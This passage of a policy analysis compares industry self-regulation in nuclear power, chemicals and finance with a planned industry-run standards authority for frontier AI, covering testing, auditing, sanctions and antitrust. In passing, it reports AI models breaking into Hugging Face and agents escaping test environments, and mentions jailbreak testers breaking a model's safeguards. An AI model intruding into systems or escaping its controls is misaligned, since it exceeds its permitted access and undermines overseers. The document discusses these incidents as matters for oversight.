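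| Result | No fall in pollution; probably fewer accidents | Large improvement with several possible causes | Better reports; unknown effect on disinformation |

### Number of firms and shared reputation

The Frontier Model Forum has far fewer members than INPO, which should make cooperation easier. But INPO covered its whole industry, and nobody could compete with its members by running an unlicensed reactor abroad. The forum's members compete with xAI and the leading Chinese developers, which are not members, and customers can download some of the Chinese models. Even if the forum's members kept all their promises to one another, much of the risk could remain.

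The nuclear operators also had more to fear from one another's mistakes. Taylor and Wolak argue that a single accident might close every nuclear plant, because the public could get electricity from other sources. They contrast this with banking, which people regard as essential, so a crisis is less likely to shut down the whole industry.

AI seems closer to banking in this respect. Governments want its economic and military benefits, and many businesses already depend on it. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, other developers did not have to take their models offline. The US order in June that led Anthropic to withdraw two models applied only to Anthropic. Developers' reputations are partly linked, and a far worse incident could bring restrictions on all of them. But so far, a company has had reason to expect that the authorities will not restrict it because of a rival's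 failure.

Competition is another reason to expect self-regulation to work less well in AI than in nuclear power. Regulators set the revenue that nuclear operators could earn, which limited the reward for taking risks. Taylor and Wolak warned that later changes in the electricity market had increased the conflict between safety and financial interests. AI developers have never been protected from competition by regulated revenue, and competition was Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pledge to pause.

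### Measurement and inspection

Researchers could expose the failings of Responsible Care because the government had required every sizeable plant, member or not, to report the same chemicals in the same units. King and Lenox noted that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI is probably one of them. Test results exist, including jailbreak success rates, but developers choose many of their own tests and replace their models every few months. The worst harms, such as a pandemic started with a model's help, have no past rate to compare with.

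A regulator could still obtain useful measures by requiring every large developer to report how often its agents escaped from a test environment, how long it took to repair a serious weakness, and how well each new model withstood a standard set of attacks. The measures would need careful definition, because an agent used for a million tasks will have more incidents than one used for a thousand. But even a crude measure, applied to every large developer, would let people compare signatories with non-signatories, which nobody can do now.

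Inspection will help only if inspectors check the right things. An audit that confirms a developer has a safety framework, a responsible executive and an annual review would closely resemble the certification that made no discernible difference in the chemical industry. A more useful auditor would try to break the safeguards, examine the records of pre-release tests, and check whether the company delayed or changed a launch because of the results. FAR.AI's testers broke a Google model's safeguards and learned something they could not have learned from reading Google's framework.

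INPO's use of peer inspectors is harder to copy. Engineers from one power company can inspect another's reactor without learning much that would help their employer win its customers. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would see its most valuable secrets, and both companies' lawyers would worry about antitrust law. Independent evaluators, or former employees who accept limits on where they work next, would be a safer choice. They would need as much access as a peer inspector, which voluntary arrangements have rarely given them.

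### Sanctions and the government backstop

The private ranking would be the easiest of INPO's sanctions for AI companies to adopt. If the forum had outside testers grade each member's safeguards and showed all the grades to all six chief executives, a company with weak safeguards would know that its rivals could see them. This would require no new law and would not reveal methods of attack to the public. It would probably work better at getting companies to make cheap fixes than at getting them to delay a profitable model.

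Insurance could add a financial penalty for poor test results if developers had to buy cover for serious harm and insurers based the price on those results. Nuclear insurers can draw on decades of operating records, but an insurer covering AI catastrophes would have almost none, and might have to charge every developer a similar price or refuse cover. A developer that didn't need the insurance could ignore the price.

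Government backing is stronger in Europe than in the United States. A company that abandons the EU's AI code still faces the AI Act, much as Twitter still faced the Digital Services Act after leaving the EU's disinformation code. In the United States, the fines in state laws are too small to deter a large developer, and Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. No authority examines AI developers on anything like the scale at which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees reactors. The NRC had about 4,000 staff and a budget of $1 billion when Taylor and Wolak wrote, and no one may run a reactor without its licence.

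The US government can still act forcefully, as it did against Anthropic in June 2026. But a sudden order is nearly the opposite of the steady surveillance that Short and Toffel found effective. Companies that promised to cooperate in the following weeks did so under something close to an explicit threat, and facilities in Short and Toffel's study were less likely to follow through when they had been explicitly threatened.

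Regulators could also repeat the mistake that Li and Khanna documented in the chemical industry, where regulators watched members of a code less closely. The EU has already told companies that signing its AI code may bring them less scrutiny. That is a reasonable incentive to sign, but the AI Office should fully inspect a random sample of signatories each year. The inspections would show whether signing is associated with safer conduct and give signatories a reason to keep their promises.

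## Could an industry-run standards authority control frontier AI risks?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a self-regulatory organisation with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They are modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates US stockbrokers under government supervision. The AI authority would start without that supervision. It could still improve how developers test models and report incidents, but under the plans reported so far it could not stop a developer that refused to cooperate.

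### How a federal plan became a private one

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published the original proposal in July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wanted the United States to create a standards body that industry would mostly fund and the federal government would oversee. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

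The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored highly enough on them would count as a frontier model, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were open. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before release in the United States. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers if the risks became serious enough.

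Demis Hassabis hoped to have his proposed watchdog running within months, ideally by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Three days after he published the proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been involved in developing, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes.

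The administration drafted an executive order. Two people who had seen the draft described it to The Information for *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Stan writes that the order stalled because it failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of later reporting by The Information, blames opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Both accounts could be true, since Zuckerberg and Huang may have persuaded officials not to support the order.

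*Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) describes Politico's reporting that Zuckerberg raised concerns about a national AI regulator in a call to President Trump in mid-August. By early September the White House was choosing between a body like FINRA and a voluntary ratings scheme like the film industry's. The public evidence about Huang is less specific. He told a conference on 14 September that the prediction that AI could destroy humanity "is not grounded on science", which addresses the risk but not a standards body.

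The White House then reportedly told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. The companies were already talking when Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027.

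Five days after that, Trump signed a rival text, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives had agreed over lunch. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), it asks developers for four layers of safety controls but sets no deadlines or penalties. Zuckerberg drafted it and Huang helped gather support, but Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Zuckerberg had argued against a regulator, so this weak pledge looks like an attempt to forestall one, although he said the accord was only a start.

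The standards authority was still at the planning stage in late September, and much of the public information about it comes from anonymous sources.

| Detail | Who is behind it |
|---|---|
| Hassabis's design | Hassabis, in his own essay |
| The three companies are working on a standards body | OpenAI, on the record |
| Contents of the draft executive order | Two unnamed people who had seen it |
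| Zuckerberg's call to Trump | Press reports of a private conversation |
| White House advice to agree on standards first | Unnamed sources |
| The authority's name, launch date and lack of government oversight | Unnamed people familiar with the plan |
| Its functions and possible leaders | Unnamed people familiar with the plan |
| Zuckerberg's drafting of the accord | Unnamed sources who spoke to Semafor and Politico |

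The details about possible leaders are the least certain. 李 names Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June 2026; Condoleezza Rice, a former Secretary of State; and Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy under President Biden. Some of the people on the list had not been contacted. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive.

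### What the authority would do

The authority would reportedly have four main jobs, and the first is to support outside testing before a model's release. Common tests would let people compare models from different developers, which is difficult when each company designs its own. Hassabis suggested updating the tests about every three months and eventually keeping some of them secret, so that developers could not train their models to pass. The authority would also need access to models before staff start using them widely, so that it could catch dangers that arise during internal use, as in the Hugging Face intrusion.

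The authority would also write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. A shared definition of an incident would make companies' figures comparable for the first time. The usefulness of the reports would depend heavily on whether they also went to officials, as some state laws and the EU code already require for serious incidents.

Another task for the authority is to turn companies' earlier promises into defined practices. It may help most here, because many of those promises are too vague to check. Most developers have promised outside red-teaming, for example, but two days with a finished product and two months with a version without safeguards would both qualify. A defined practice could require at least four weeks of access, a version with its safeguards removed, and permission for the testers to publish their conclusions. A company that gave its testers ten days would then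 clearly have broken the rule.

Finally, the authority would set qualifications for the people and firms that audit developers. This would remove one of the industry's objections, since the software association BSA opposed audits in California partly because there was no agreed way to choose a competent auditor. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI backs another standards effort, the Appia Foundation, which plans open specifications that outside assessors can use to check whether a system meets a standard.

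Qualified auditors can still be too lenient. If a developer can choose any certified firm and pays it directly, the firms have a reason to compete by being easy to satisfy. The authority could prevent this by assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund.

### What the companies have not settled

The authority has no published membership rules. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, but that the authority's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Leaving Meta out would create a large gap, since the company already belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. The authority could test an open-weight model without its developer's help, but only after release.

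Nor have the companies explained how they would enforce the rules. They might rely on publicity, contracts, expulsion or some mixture of these.

The division of work with the government is also undecided. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already tests frontier models. Some people in the companies' working group think it has too few resources and want to add tests of their own. A private body could pay higher salaries and buy more computing power, while government testers can use classified information about weapons and foreign hackers. One reasonable arrangement would leave national security tests to CAISI and give the authority the rest. Without a clear division, a developer that did badly in one set of tests could advertise its results in the other.

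Security would be difficult under any arrangement. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that a body with early access to every leading developer's models would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies, and that its findings could be national security secrets. FINRA has never had to manage similar security risks.

### FINRA's powers

FINRA writes rules for brokers, watches the markets for manipulation, licenses people who sell securities and settles disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). It is a non-profit funded by its members' fees, so its structure resembles that of the body the AI companies want. The two are less alike in their power, because federal law backs each step of FINRA's work.

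FINRA's authority starts with compulsory membership. Under the Securities Exchange Act, almost every firm that trades securities with the public must join a registered association, and FINRA, with more than 3,000 member firms, is the only one. A broker that dislikes the rules therefore can't resign and keep trading with the public.

FINRA has to submit its rules to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency. The SEC publishes most proposals for comment, which gives customers and smaller firms a chance to object to a rule that favours the largest members before it takes effect. The SEC can reject proposals, and it can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

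FINRA sends examiners to check whether firms follow the rules, and it examines firms it considers risky more often. It can demand documents and testimony, and it can bar people from the industry if they refuse to provide them.

When FINRA finds a violation, it can fine, suspend or expel the firm. An expelled firm can no longer deal with the public. In 2021 FINRA ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, its largest penalty at the time, for failures that included misleading customers and having outages that locked them out of their accounts. Firms can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

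| Power | FINRA | AI authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for almost all brokers | Undecided; no law requires it |
| Approval of rules | The SEC reviews them | No government oversight |
| Examinations | Can demand documents and testimony | May support or run tests; no known right to demand evidence |
| Fines | Yes, with appeals to the SEC | None announced |
| Expulsion | Ends a firm's business with the public | Would leave the company free to sell its models |
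| Public oversight of the body itself | The SEC can discipline FINRA | None |

The AI companies could create some of these powers by contract. Each member could agree to inspections and deposit money that it would lose if it broke a rule. If skipping a 30-day review would earn a developer an extra $200 million, the deposit needed to deter it would be more than $200 million if the authority were certain to notice, and more than $400 million if the chance of detection were only even. Companies that have never accepted a fixed penalty for breaking a pledge may not agree to that, and any of them could leave before a profitable launch unless the contract prevented it.

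Customers could add to the pressure. If governments, banks and cloud platforms bought only models that had passed the authority's tests, developers whose models failed would lose sales even without a law. Film ratings work partly this way, because many cinemas are reluctant to show unrated films. But AI developers can sell models directly over the internet or let people download them, so they depend less on intermediaries than film studios do.

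Congress could give the authority legal powers, but a government agency would probably have to supervise it. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought the broker would probably succeed in arguing that a private body could not exercise this power unsupervised. A private authority that could keep a model off the US market would face the same challenge.

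### How well has FINRA worked?

Even with these powers, FINRA has had mixed results. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, found that about 7% of advisers in FINRA's public database had a record of misconduct, which includes customer settlements as well as official penalties. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of the ones who did found work in the industry again within a year.

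These figures show that FINRA has let many repeat offenders keep working. Nearly every broker is a member, so there is no comparison group to show how much misconduct there would be without FINRA. FINRA deserves some credit for the study, which would have been impossible without a public record of individual violations. The AI companies have not said whether their authority would publish a similar record.

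FINRA has also missed a large fraud. A review that its board commissioned in 2009 found that at least five sources had warned FINRA's predecessor between 2003 and 2005 about certificates of deposit sold by Allen Stanford's companies. The scheme collapsed in 2009 with losses of about $7 billion. Government supervision didn't help in this case, because SEC staff had suspected Stanford since 1997 and also failed to stop him.

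An AI authority's task would be harder than FINRA's in one respect, because it would be trying to prevent disasters that may never have happened before, whereas FINRA can learn from thousands of complaints a year. But the AI authority would have far fewer companies to watch, so it could examine each of them closely.

### Antitrust limits on standards and slowdowns

Rivals that write safety standards together are making an agreement, and the main US antitrust law, the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of joint standards against the harm to competition. A requirement that models resist known jailbreaks would probably survive this test, because it protects the public and leaves companies free to compete on everything else.

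Under a 2004 law, standards bodies that notify the government of their work can owe only the actual losses they cause, not the triple damages that antitrust plaintiffs normally receive. To qualify, a body must have open and balanced procedures with a right of appeal, so an authority that three companies controlled in private might not be eligible. The protection also doesn't extend to the companies taking part.

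The biggest danger is that a standard shuts out a competitor. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit packed a meeting with new voters to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used electrical code. The Supreme Court refused to shield them from antitrust liability. A safety standard that no open-weight model could meet, however low its risk, would invite a similar lawsuit.

A joint slowdown is much riskier legally. Courts can condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without weighing its benefits, and good intentions are a poor defence. In a 1978 case, a society of engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court rejected the idea that competition itself was dangerous. Developers that privately agreed to stop training for six months might have to make a similar argument.

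| Joint action | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Publish a common test that each company may use as it likes | Low |
| Require members to pass the test before release | Moderate, and higher if the test excludes rivals |
| Refuse to supply computing power to developers that don't join | High, because it resembles a boycott |
| Stop training new models for six months | High |
| Ask Congress together to order a pause | Very low, because the law protects joint lobbying |

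Some cases would be less clear. If an outside test found that a particular kind of agent could escape its controls, an agreement among companies to withhold such agents until the flaw was fixed would look more like a safety standard than a limit on output. The companies would have a stronger case if the agreement had a fixed end point and the tester was independent.

Antitrust law can also protect safety. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay the technology, and the carmakers settled the case. AI companies could likewise use a shared standard to avoid competing on safety, for instance by agreeing that none of them would exceed the minimum.

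The White House's reported request that the companies agree among themselves gives them little protection from antitrust law. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that informal approval from officials does not create immunity. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, but this doesn't stop private lawsuits. Congress could grant an exemption. FINRA's rules have considerable protection because Congress put the SEC in charge of them. By dropping government oversight, the AI companies have therefore made it legally harder to coordinate the slowdown that Hassabis proposed.

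### Barriers for smaller and open developers

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading US laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to the dominant companies deciding who would write them. 李 reports similar fears in the industry that open-source developers would have to meet standards they had little part in setting.

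In response, Hassabis proposed exempting models below the frontier and giving open-source developers a place on the board. The exemption would spare most startups but do less for a company just below the threshold, which would have to pay for testing when it was about to become a serious competitor. The three companies have not said whether they will keep either part of his proposal.

How the authority wrote its tests would also affect which models could pass. A rule that developers must monitor users would automatically exclude open-weight models. A test of how much a model helps an amateur make a pathogen could apply to all models, with closed models tested with their safeguards in place and open models tested after an attempt to remove theirs. Open models might still fail more often, but they would fail because of a measured danger. The authority could reduce the burden on small developers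 by basing fees on revenue and publishing its test methods before using them.

### Conflicts of interest

The authority would depend on money from companies it was supposed to judge. The Council on Foreign Relations compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities. A rating agency that was too strict could lose business to another. An AI authority with no competitor would avoid that pressure, but if three companies each paid a third of its budget, any one of them could threaten to leave and withdraw its share.

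Industry funding has a practical justification. Hassabis argued that testing needs expensive computing power and staff whom developers would otherwise hire, and a small government office cannot provide most of the money. FINRA reduces the conflict of interest that industry funding creates by giving public representatives more board seats than the industry. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, this safeguard can weaken over time if the public members have or acquire ties to the companies.

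The Council on Foreign Relations instead proposes that only neutral, non-industry funds pay for deciding what counts as safe, while AI companies pay for shared testing equipment and software. This division is sensible because companies have the most to gain from influencing the definition of "safe". But it still requires finding a neutral funder that is large and patient enough. A compulsory fee, set by law and collected by a public agency, would also stop companies from threatening to withhold their contributions.

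### Private standards or public law

The authority could also make lawmakers think the problem was under control. Steele (2026), writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a US think tank, uses the history of finance to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. The concern fits the theory that companies may offer part of what a law would achieve in order to weaken demand for the rest. It is more pressing because Trump expressed a preference for self-regulation at the September lunch (The New Indian Express, *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*, 2026).

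The companies can reply that they tried the federal route first and that waiting for Congress would leave developers without common tests. Their standards could also make a later law easier to write, since lawmakers often start from what developers already do. Observers can judge the companies' intentions partly by whether they support bills that would make the authority's standards binding or cite the authority as a reason to oppose such bills.

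Some people distrust the government more than the companies. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under White House control. In June, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models without publishing its reasons, which lends this view some support. But Congress could create an agency that is independent of the White House and doesn't depend on developers. Its leaders could serve fixed terms and be required to explain their decisions, which courts could review.

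A coalition letter in September 2026 asked for standards set by government. Compared with the companies' plan, this would give the public a formal way to influence the rules, and a law could apply those rules to Meta, xAI and open-weight developers as well as to willing members. Government standards would also avoid most of the antitrust problem. But the government has limited capacity and has recently been secretive. Officials would not be very accountable for standards they kept out of public view, as the White House did with its testing framework.

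| Proposal | Who would set the standards | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Authority planned by the three companies | A private body | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Hassabis's July proposal | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | The body, once passing its tests became compulsory |
| Amodei's proposed agency | The federal government | The agency, from its first day |
| Coalition letter | The federal government | The government, if a law gave it the power |

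The government can set standards without having officials design every test. Congress could require the largest developers to join an authority whose experts would propose the tests, and a federal agency would decide whether to approve them after public comment. This would resemble FINRA much more closely than the companies' current plan does. The agency would need enough technical staff of its own to recognise a weak test, and the power to write a stronger one if the authority refused to.
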